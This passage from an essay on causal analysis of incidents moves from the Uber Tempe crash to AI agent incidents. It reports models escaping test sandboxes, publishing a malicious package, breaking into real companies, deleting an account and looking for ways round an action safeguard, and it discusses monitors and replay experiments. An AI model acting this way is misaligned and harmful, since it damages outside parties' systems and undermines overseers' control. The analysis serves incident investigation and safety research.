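- Known facts or well-supported regularities should connect the change to the outcome.
- No later event should restore the outcome. Without the assassination, another crisis might still have led to war.

The last check is the easiest to forget, because the investigator has to think about events that never happened.

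### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

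The car's records let the board reconstruct the last few seconds in unusual detail.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; the system assumes it is stationary |
| 4.2 | The system classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
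| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

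Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash. It is weaker evidence of which fault mattered, because the new version made several substantial changes at once. It kept an object's history after reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalking and handled emergencies differently. Uber's engineers also knew which crash the software had to avoid.

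Uber's car had two rules that limited emergency braking, and the second was something like a backup cause of the failure to brake hard. The first rule delayed braking for one second after the system detected an emergency, because Uber worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. Under the second, if the maximum braking allowed could not prevent a collision, the car slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. If Uber had removed only the delay, the second rule would still have prevented hard braking, since by 1.2 seconds before impact the system could not avoid the collision within its limits. If Uber had removed only the second rule, hard braking would have started 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to matter much.

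After the crash, Uber removed both restrictions and let the braking force build up four times as fast. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the three changes together would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 20 mph. The car might well still have hit the pedestrian, but she would have had a better chance of surviving. An investigator who tested each restriction separately would have wrongly concluded that neither contributed to the outcome.

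The Volvo's built-in system for detecting pedestrians and braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how it would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the collision in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities and assumed perfect sensors, so the result does not amount to an 85% chance of avoiding the crash. Volvo also had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course with the same car model, which either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

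Leaving the Volvo system on would have been a bigger change than it sounds. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems by December 2018, so a version of the change was workable. This is probably the best-supported technical counterfactual in the case.

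Records from the operator's streaming account show a television programme playing throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. If we suppose that she had kept her eyes on the road, we make a small, clear change to the facts, and one that her job required. The board confirmed that nothing blocked her view and calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

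The operator was supervising the system rather than driving, which weakens the case that paying attention would have prevented the crash. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive one might have waited to see whether the car would react. The board's conclusion that she would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force seems about right.

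**The company's safety management.** "If Uber had had a better safety culture" fails the first check because it could describe many different changes. More specific counterfactuals do better. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, then gave both jobs to one. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber also had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Regular checks might have caught this operator too, but only if she had done the same thing on earlier trips. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever examined her videos.

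The pedestrian's decision to cross passes the "but for" test, and so does her being in Tempe that evening. Because the test does little to separate the causes worth reporting from the rest, investigators need a further standard to decide which to emphasise.

### Why the board named one probable cause

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian appears in the statement only indirectly.

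The board's findings suggest a rule for ranking causes, though it did not state one. It treated software failures as normal during development and focused on whether other protections would make up for them. Uber had made the operator the main protection in an emergency. Her inattention departed from her assigned task and came shortly before the crash, and correcting it would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. It is less certain that a state permit scheme would have done so.

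Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock describe a similar pattern in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). People tend to give more causal weight to whatever departed from what was normal or expected. That is a reasonable way to speak, but the ranking of causes then depends on what people expected. The board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. If so, the operator's inattention was about as predictable as the system's misclassification of the pedestrian. Someone who expects operators to become inattentive could reasonably rank Uber's decision to rely on a single, largely unsupervised operator as the first cause.

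The order of the list does not show how much each factor contributed, either. A crash can have several causes that were each necessary for it to happen, and in that case percentages of responsibility have no obvious meaning.

### The probability that a cause was necessary

In Tempe, investigators could use braking distances and sight lines to estimate how the imagined changes would have affected the outcome. An investigator of an AI agent often has only rates, such as how often agents break a rule with and without a particular permission. These rates give only a range for what Pearl calls the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that a given violation would not have happened without the permission.

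Let p1 be the rate of violations with the permission and p0 the rate without it. If the permission was as good as randomly assigned, then:

probability of necessity ≥ (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

With p1 = 0.30 and p0 = 0.12, the lower bound is (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 and the upper bound is 1. Whenever the permission more than doubles the rate, the lower bound exceeds one half, which would meet a "more likely than not" standard of proof.

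If the permission was not randomly assigned, the calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose engineers mostly gave it to agents with very hard tasks, and those agents would have broken the rule 25% of the time even without it. The correct lower bound is then 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17.

A low bound doesn't rule out the suspected cause. If the two rates are equal, the bound is zero, but the permission might still have caused some violations while preventing as many others.

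Process tracers hope to narrow the range by looking at what happened between cause and outcome. Philip Dawid, Macartan Humphreys and Monica Musio found in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) that seeing the intermediate steps occur improves the bounds only modestly, even when the cause works entirely through a chain of observable steps and the researcher knows every probability along it.

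For example, suppose that the permission affects violations only by making agents search for credentials, and that no hidden factor influences both the search and the violation.

| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent searches | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a violation if it searches | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probability of a violation if it does not | 0.06 | 0.06 |
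| Overall probability of a violation | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Suppose an agent with the permission broke the rule, and its transcript shows that it searched. The lower bound rises from 0.60 to 0.18 ÷ (0.80 × 0.36), or about 0.63. The increase is small because 96% of violations with the permission involve a search. If violations were impossible without a search, observing the search would not change the bound.

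Finding that the agent did *not* search would be far more informative. As in the message-board example, it would rule out the suspected cause, as long as the permission never discourages searching.

A complete chain of steps is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks. The transcript shows that the agent searched, but not whether it would have searched without the permission. Investigators can sometimes test this by removing the permission and running the agent again.

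### Anthropic's claim about isolation

After four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that it believed the incidents would not have occurred "had the environments been isolated from the internet as ...". The proposed change is clear and small, since someone had already meant to isolate the environments and had told the models that they had no internet connection. Isolation is also strongly linked to the outcome, because a model with no route to outside systems cannot attack them.

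The fourth check is less reassuring, because correctly configured isolation can still fail, as it did at OpenAI, where agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's simulated tests suggest that some of its models would have tried to escape. Mythos 5 attempted to cross a sandbox boundary in 59% of runs in which it could not finish its task otherwise. That figure overstates the risk to the extent that the four original exercises had solutions inside the boundary. But in its real incident Mythos 5 reached the internet by its 30th action out of nearly 1,900, so we can learn almost nothing from the record about what it would have done if that route had been closed.

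If "isolated" means that nothing could get out, the claim is true by definition and a laboratory learns little from it. If it means that the partner had configured the network correctly, the claim is probably true of these four incidents, though less certain than it sounds.

Anthropic also tested which of its other safeguards would have worked. Its cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests to released models, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. With those classifiers on there would have been no test, so this counterfactual changes far more than the outcome. (They also flagged more than 40% of turns when Anthropic scored the models' actions alone.)

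The safeguard in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's individual actions, is a more useful comparison. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. After a block, Mythos 5 often looked for a way around it. Anthropic saw only simple attempts and thinks the safeguard would broadly have succeeded, but acknowledges it did not test this enough to know how often Mythos 5 would get past the safeguard.

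### OpenAI's claim about monitoring

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that before the incident it had monitors that read the reasoning of many of its models, but they did not run on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

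OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the alarm. Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, and the first known commands on Hugging Face's production systems came on July 11. An alarm "more than a day" before the breach could therefore have come at the first escape or more than two days after it.

Hindsight may also bias the result. For its retrospective review, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed monitor received the same improvements. If it did, the deployed monitor's success on the July transcripts is a poor guide to how it would have performed on behaviour nobody had seen before.

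Even if the claim is right, it concerns only an alarm. To prevent the breach, staff would also have had to stop the run and keep it from resuming in a similar form. Earlier events give reason to doubt that they would have succeeded. Staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert, and agents got back onto the internet soon after the repairs in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed and failed to act on several warnings.

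Illustrative probabilities show how much these later steps matter. If the monitor has a 0.95 chance of paging someone in time, staff have a 0.7 chance of stopping the run, and the stop has a 0.8 chance of lasting, then the chance of prevention is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.53. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 0.56.

OpenAI has since changed its response to alerts as well. For the most severe ones, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have changed the decision on June 27. The people who received the alarm in June had already spotted much of the behaviour, so the rule may be a more important change than the monitor, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reasonably calls the ability to spot such behaviour in real time critical to preventing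 another breach.

OpenAI also reports that models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions it uses in production. The probability of the incident would not necessarily have dropped as much, because a single agent could have started it. Suppose 1,200 agents each have an independent 5% chance of starting an attack. At least one almost certainly will. If each agent's chance falls to 0.05%, the probability that at least one starts an attack is still about 45%. If the agents share a message board, they can also all use what one of them discovers.

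### The cause and the cheapest place to stop it

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Finding that party is a different task from finding the cause. According to *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, analysts using the engineering method of multilinear events sequencing also separate the two tasks, working out the causal relationships before marking the points where someone could intervene.

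Before the fire on the Nanticoke, an engineer reassembled the fuel filter with an old gasket because the ship had no spares. The gasket's deformation may have contributed to the leak, but nobody could be sure. Carrying a few spares would still be sensible, because they cost almost nothing compared with a fire. A remedy that cheap doesn't need strong proof that its absence caused the incident.

The NTSB did something similar in Tempe. It named an inattentive operator as the probable cause, but addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. They went to Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of state vehicle authorities, and covered safety plans, the review of those plans, and safety management. The board had just explained why telling people to pay attention would not work well, even though it would have addressed the probable cause most directly.

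For the Anthropic incidents, the easiest remedy is to check the network before each test. Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", and the models' behaviour a second failure that the error exposed. That behaviour is much harder to change than the network configuration. Anthropic had left out of Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but it cannot promise that restoring such exercises will be enough. Still, closing a connection prevents only harm that has to pass through it, and a model with the same disposition may next have a legitimate connection to the systems it could damage.

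## Re-running an AI system with one thing changed

Investigators can come close to replaying an AI agent's decision with one thing changed. If the developer has kept the model and the transcript, they can go back to the point just before the decision, change a line, and run the model again as many times as they like. No memory of earlier runs carries over, so each run starts from the same point. This isn't possible with a person. After the Tempe crash, Volvo could simulate how its brakes would have responded, but no one could put the operator back in the car, with no memory of the accident, to see whether she would watch the road.

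Researchers call re-running an AI system with one thing changed "resampling". It lets investigators estimate how often the model would have acted differently if some detail had been different, which they can't do from a transcript alone. It also helps when engineers give a permission mainly to agents with hard tasks. Ordinary failure rates then mix the effect of the permission with the difficulty of the tasks, but resampling avoids this because the investigator runs the same transcript, and so the same task, with and without the edit.

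### How to run a replay

1. Choose the decision point. It should come late enough for the model to have the options it had in the incident, and before it has committed itself to one of them.
2. Write down the rival explanations and what each predicts about the edit. If they all predict the same result, the edit is useless.
3. Edit one element of the transcript, such as a tool result, an instruction or a sentence of the model's reasoning.
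4. Run the edited and unedited versions many times.
5. Grade every run against a definition of the outcome written in advance.
6. Compare the edited runs with the unedited baseline. The incident itself is no substitute for a baseline, because it is a single run and may have been an unusual one.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If an edit cuts the rate of an action from 69% to 23%, about 15 runs of each version give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. A fall from 45% to 35% requires about 370 runs of each for the same chance. A small replay that shows no significant difference has therefore usually ruled out only a large effect.

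Changing just one thing is also hard. Adding a sentence about the target gives the model new information, but it also interrupts the model's reasoning. In one Anthropic experiment, an internal research model backed off in 14% of runs when a neutral sentence was added to its reasoning, up from 5.5% without it. Investigators should therefore include a control edit that adds similar text without the information they want to test.

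AISI made a less obtrusive edit when it replayed Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary so that the model would treat each added fact as something it had already learned. The original summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the real internet as simulated, so the researchers replaced this language in every version, including the baseline. That made the added facts easier to test, but the replays can't be used to tell how much the model's own misleading labels contributed to the attack.

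### Anthropic's July and September explanations

In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The models wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. On this account, the models had followed their instructions under a false impression that people had given them.

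The July report already contained evidence that fitted this account poorly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that its target was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated.

In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and attributed the attacks to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The July report had appeared only a week after the transcript review began, and Anthropic blamed the mistake partly on its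 wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

According to both reports, the misconfiguration let the models reach real systems. The reports differ on why the models then attacked what they found. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by citing the models' own statements. By September, it had run replays to test whether the models' actions depended on what they said they believed.

### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

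Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It found a document saying that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain software package, but the package did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it. It spent most of the session getting an account it could use to publish the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that firm's live database.

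Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake, attacking because it believed the internet was simulated. If so, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Alternatively, it may have been set on its plan and called the internet simulated because that made the plan acceptable. In that case, better evidence should change its stated reasoning more than its actions.

Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that the system was real. It showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

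The gap is large, but 79% is too high a standard for the original run. The separate instances hadn't seen the prompt saying that there was no internet access, which a careful agent would have given some weight. Anthropic also asked them directly whether each result looked real, while Mythos 5 was working on a task. Even so, a prompt that might be mistaken hardly justifies finding signs of reality in only three results over nearly 1,900 actions.

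Anthropic tested the explanations more directly by editing the transcript and restarting it at action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The edits added technical details suggesting that the systems were real or, in a control version, fake. When the details suggested real systems, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs in every version. When restarted at action 58, while it was still exploring, the model acted outside its sandbox in 74% to 89% of runs, and the added details had no clear effect.

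This is evidence against an honest mistake, but weaker evidence than the rise from 11% to 88% suggests, because a model can mention that something might be real while still thinking it very unlikely. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of these runs whether it might be affecting real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 10% of baseline runs and 17% of runs with the signs of reality, and the margins of error overlapped. The edits may have changed what the model mentioned much more than what it believed. If so, the steady rate of harmful action mainly shows that Mythos 5 was reckless, but not necessarily insincere, in that it would take a risk with other people's systems when it thought the risk was small.

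A blunter edit did change the model's behaviour. Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The rate at which Mythos 5 pursued its original route to publishing the package fell to 0%, though in 22% of runs it went looking for a simulated registry to use instead. So its beliefs about reality did matter once it had no room for doubt. (The line also answers the very question at issue, which few real tool results would do, and the model may have read it as a hint to stop.)

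### What a scope reminder can do

In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In a later, related experiment, Anthropic inserted a message at various points before a harmful action, telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
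|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

The 40% stopping rate applies only to runs whose transcript shows the model carrying on for three turns after a reminder. Investigators create such a transcript when they insert the reminder three turns back and keep the original turns that followed. If the reminder had been given during a live run, about 90% of runs would have stopped as soon as it arrived, so the 90% is more relevant to prevention.

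We can't tell from either figure what would have happened if the prompt had defined the scope from the beginning. The reminder would then have been dozens of actions old when Mythos 5 made its plan, but the model would have read it before any harmful plan was under way. To find out, Anthropic would have to rerun the exercise from the start. It would also need a full rerun to test the effect of the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, an obvious possible cause. If an investigator deleted that sentence and restarted at action 67, the transcript would still contain dozens of turns of reasoning that relied on it.

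### AISI's replay of a different Mythos 5 incident

AISI's replays help address the doubt about whether the edits had changed what the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues prepared 16 clarifications for the summary. Some indicated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and others indicated that attacking the maintainer would be pointless or harmful. They did 25 runs with Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also asked it direct questions about the same situations.

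With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

A model that answers correctly when asked about its surroundings but attacks anyway has not simply misread them. But it may not have considered the question without being asked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in these AISI replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If a model doesn't think about harm until someone raises it, a harness that regularly prompts it to do so might help, though AISI did not test one.

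AISI also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. AISI listed 15 kinds of reasoning that it considered clearly invalid, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion.

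The model's answers also got worse as the attack went on. AISI questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications, and its answers increasingly described the maintainer as simulated. A separate model, judging only the tool results, rated them as evidence against this in 18 runs, neutral in 6 and supporting a link to the exercise in 1. In Anthropic's incident, too, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects peaked at about 88% soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan and fell to about 15% by action 250.

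The two investigations used different incidents and edited the record in different ways, but both found that evidence about whether the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did, and that an explicit statement or prohibition had a large effect. Their agreement adds some support to these findings, but less than it would if the two teams had not shared and discussed their results. The investigations make it fairly clear that a sincere belief in a simulation does not explain these attacks by itself. It is much less clear whether the belief was sincere. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and it considers hints of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity inconclusive.

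### Opus 4.7 and the missing warning

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It broke into that company's application, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked the same company, and Anthropic focused on the most aggressive one.

In this case the model wrote plainly in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, Opus 4.7 answered that the company was a real business 89% of the time, and that the model itself was authorised to be there 75% of the time. It seemed to assume that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part. Anthropic therefore tested whether a mistaken belief about permission explained the behaviour, by comparing edits about permission with one about whether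 the company was real.

| Version of the transcript | Only read data or pages | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

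The registration record made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. The notice and the operator's message made a large difference, which supports the explanation about permission. But both edits contain an order as well as information, and a model that had never thought about permission might also obey a notice to keep out. In the replays, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. When Anthropic asked it who exactly had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. An edit that only gave information, such as a list of participating companies that omits this one, would separate the two possibilities better.

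The lower bound on the probability of necessity, which compares the rate of an outcome with and without a suspected cause, applies well here. The suspected cause is the absence of a warning, and the investigators themselves controlled which runs had one:

(0.69 − 0.23) ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.67

So in at least two-thirds of the replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company, it would have held back if the notice had been there. If the original run was a typical draw from the same distribution, there is also at least a two-thirds chance that the notice would have made Opus 4.7 hold back in that run.

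That figure has a wide margin of error. The published percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version, and at that sample size, sampling error alone would put the bound anywhere between about 0.42 and 0.81. The bound also depends on what counts as the outcome. For the more serious actions in the third column, it is (20.8 − 2.1) ÷ 20.8, or about 0.90, but those actions occurred in only about ten runs of one version and one run of the other, so the range is about 0.25 to 0.99.

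The bound also depends on the length of the replay, which covers a short stretch, while the real attack went on for well over a hundred actions. Suppose the model had five independent opportunities to act, with the same rates each time. It would act at least once in 99.7% of runs without the notice and 73% of runs with it, and the bound would fall to 0.27. If a model that heeds the notice once keeps heeding it, the bound stays near 0.67, but the momentum effect gives some reason to doubt that the model would.

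The open network was also necessary, so 0.67 is not the missing warning's share of the blame. The laboratory could not have added the warning itself, because it would have had to appear on the company's own system. The finding about the operator's message is more useful to a laboratory, because the message stopped every replay and would take almost no effort to send. However, someone would have to notice in time that the agent had reached a real company.

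### Where replays can mislead

A replay includes everything the agent had done before the chosen point. Anthropic notes that some misconduct in its replays may simply continue earlier misconduct in the transcript. The figures for Opus 4.7 therefore apply to a model that had already spent 1,800 actions failing at its task. They don't show how often the model would get into that position.

Running the exercise from the beginning avoids this problem but creates others. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran it 150 times, and the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. But an AI auditor managed each run and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rate is probably higher than it would be in a fixed test.

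A re-run also has to simulate the world beyond the transcript. Neither Anthropic nor AISI could let the model attack real systems again, so another model wrote the tool results. This hardly matters when replaying one turn, because the model makes its choice before it sees any simulated result. Over AISI's 50 turns, the simulated responses from maintainers and websites become part of the experiment.

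A model that notices that a replay is simulated may attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fake, or hold back because it suspects a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of its runs whether its tool results were simulated, which is low enough to leave the main findings intact. Replays will probably become harder to interpret as models get better at spotting them.

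Both teams used models to grade the runs. Anthropic trusts its comparisons between versions more than its absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect each version alike. That is reasonable as long as the edit doesn't change how the grader scores. A grader that reads a notice forbidding access might count harmless page views as attacks, and the model's excuses might also skew its grades. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, actions and results. Graders should therefore see as little of the reasoning and the edit as possible.

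Replays also require the model to be available. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the METR and Redwood researchers could not run a test that might have largely settled what the agents' goal was. They could have added a file listing showing that Hugging Face held scoring code but no solutions. Far fewer agents should have joined the attack if their main goal was to get solutions, but the listing should have made little difference if their main goal was to understand the scorer. A laboratory that withdraws a dangerous model from use can still keep a secured copy for investigators, along with the exact prompts, tools and settings.

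So far, Anthropic has chosen the decision points, edits and graders for the replays of its own incidents. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As of early December 2026, METR appears not to have published its findings. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine it, but they would need access to the model to repeat the experiments.

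### Looking for causes in training

A replay starts with a finished model. It can show that Opus 4.7 responds to a notice or that Mythos 5 disregards signs that a situation is real, but it cannot show what in training produced those dispositions, because nobody can rerun months of training a hundred times with one exercise removed. Anthropic looked for training causes in other ways and found no single root cause.

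Anthropic searched training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. For Mythos 5, these made up 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour), 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Anthropic reasons that if training had rewarded the habit, it should have become more common. This is fair evidence against a general incentive, but a small group of tasks might still have rewarded the habit while the rest discouraged it, or the model might have learned to write down fewer of its excuses. The episodes were also mild. In about 42% of them, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. Anthropic is unsure how closely this relates to attacking strangers' computers.

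A narrower search found behaviour closer to the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes clustered in a subset of computer-use tasks. Flaws in some of those tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model then tried things like guessing passwords. In the incident, the model also had a hard task and no easy legitimate route, but in training it was right that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are uncertain. The idea is plausible, but this behaviour also became less common during training, and testing the idea properly would mean training a model without those tasks.

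The closest thing to a replay was a comparison of two training branches. Anthropic took a version of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training in two ways. One branch became Mythos 5, and the other had more of the exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a task is blocked. Anthropic then scored each version for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

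| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the branching point | 5.2 |
| Branch with more boundary exercises | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

This supports Anthropic's view that it was a mistake to leave such exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. But the comparison covers only two branches, and two training runs can differ by chance, however many scenarios Anthropic used to score them. When Anthropic was choosing between two candidate versions of Mythos 5, it attributed a small difference in their alignment scores to ordinary variation between runs. Those candidates also differed in a second way, since Anthropic had penalised the version it released for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. If the two branches differed in this way too, the penalty might explain some of the gap, because a model that has learned not to ask questions is less likely to check whether a target is in scope.

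The model already scored 5.2 before the branches separated, so the cause of its biased reasoning came earlier in training. The lack of the exercises therefore can't have caused it, though they may well be a good remedy.

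## Comparing a few similar cases

Most people who study an incident don't have a working copy of the model, so they can't replay its decisions, but they can compare the incident with others. Comparison can also show whether one explanation covers several incidents, which replaying a single transcript can't do.

### Mill's methods and the designs that grew out of them

Mill's methods of agreement and difference both work by elimination. With the method of agreement, the investigator rules out any circumstance that was absent from a case where the outcome occurred, and with the method of difference, any that was present in a case where it did not. Whatever remains is the cause or part of it, provided the original list of circumstances was complete.

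Mill did not expect his methods to work on whole societies. He argued that proving tariffs make a country rich would require two countries alike in everything except their tariffs, and that no such pair exists. Political scientists adapted the methods anyway. Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune set out two designs in *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970). In a most-similar design, the researcher picks cases that share as many features as possible, so that few differences could explain their different outcomes. In a most-different design, the researcher picks cases with little in common and checks whether the same relationship appears in each. If it does, the relationship can't depend on the features that vary.

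Two runs of one AI model on the same task are a nearly ideal pair for a most-similar design. Mythos 5 took AISI's security challenge 43 times and went out of bounds in 9 of those runs, so an investigator could compare one of the 9 with one of the other 34. But a model's output is partly random, so two runs can diverge within a few words. After ten hours they will differ in thousands of ways, any of which might explain why only one went out of bounds.

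A most-different pair might be the OpenAI agent given a spreadsheet task in May 2026 and an early version of Opus 4.6 given a hacking exercise by Anthropic in January. The developers, the tasks and the reasons for running the agents were all different, but both agents found that they couldn't finish and then looked for a way forward outside their environment. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to security tests. It doesn't show that being stuck caused either attempt, because many other agents with impossible tasks may have stayed inside theirs without anyone noticing.

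### The truth table

Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in *The Comparative Method* (1987) to study causes that work in combination. The researcher codes each case yes or no on several conditions and on the outcome, then makes a truth table with one row for every possible combination of conditions. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference given the other conditions in those rows, so the researcher drops it and merges the rows. Repeating this produces a short formula, such as "intrusions happen when an agent has an open connection and either a blocked task or no monitoring".

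Anthropic's four incidents look suitable for this kind of comparison because they have much in common. The details below come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The outcome being compared is whether the model stopped on its own.

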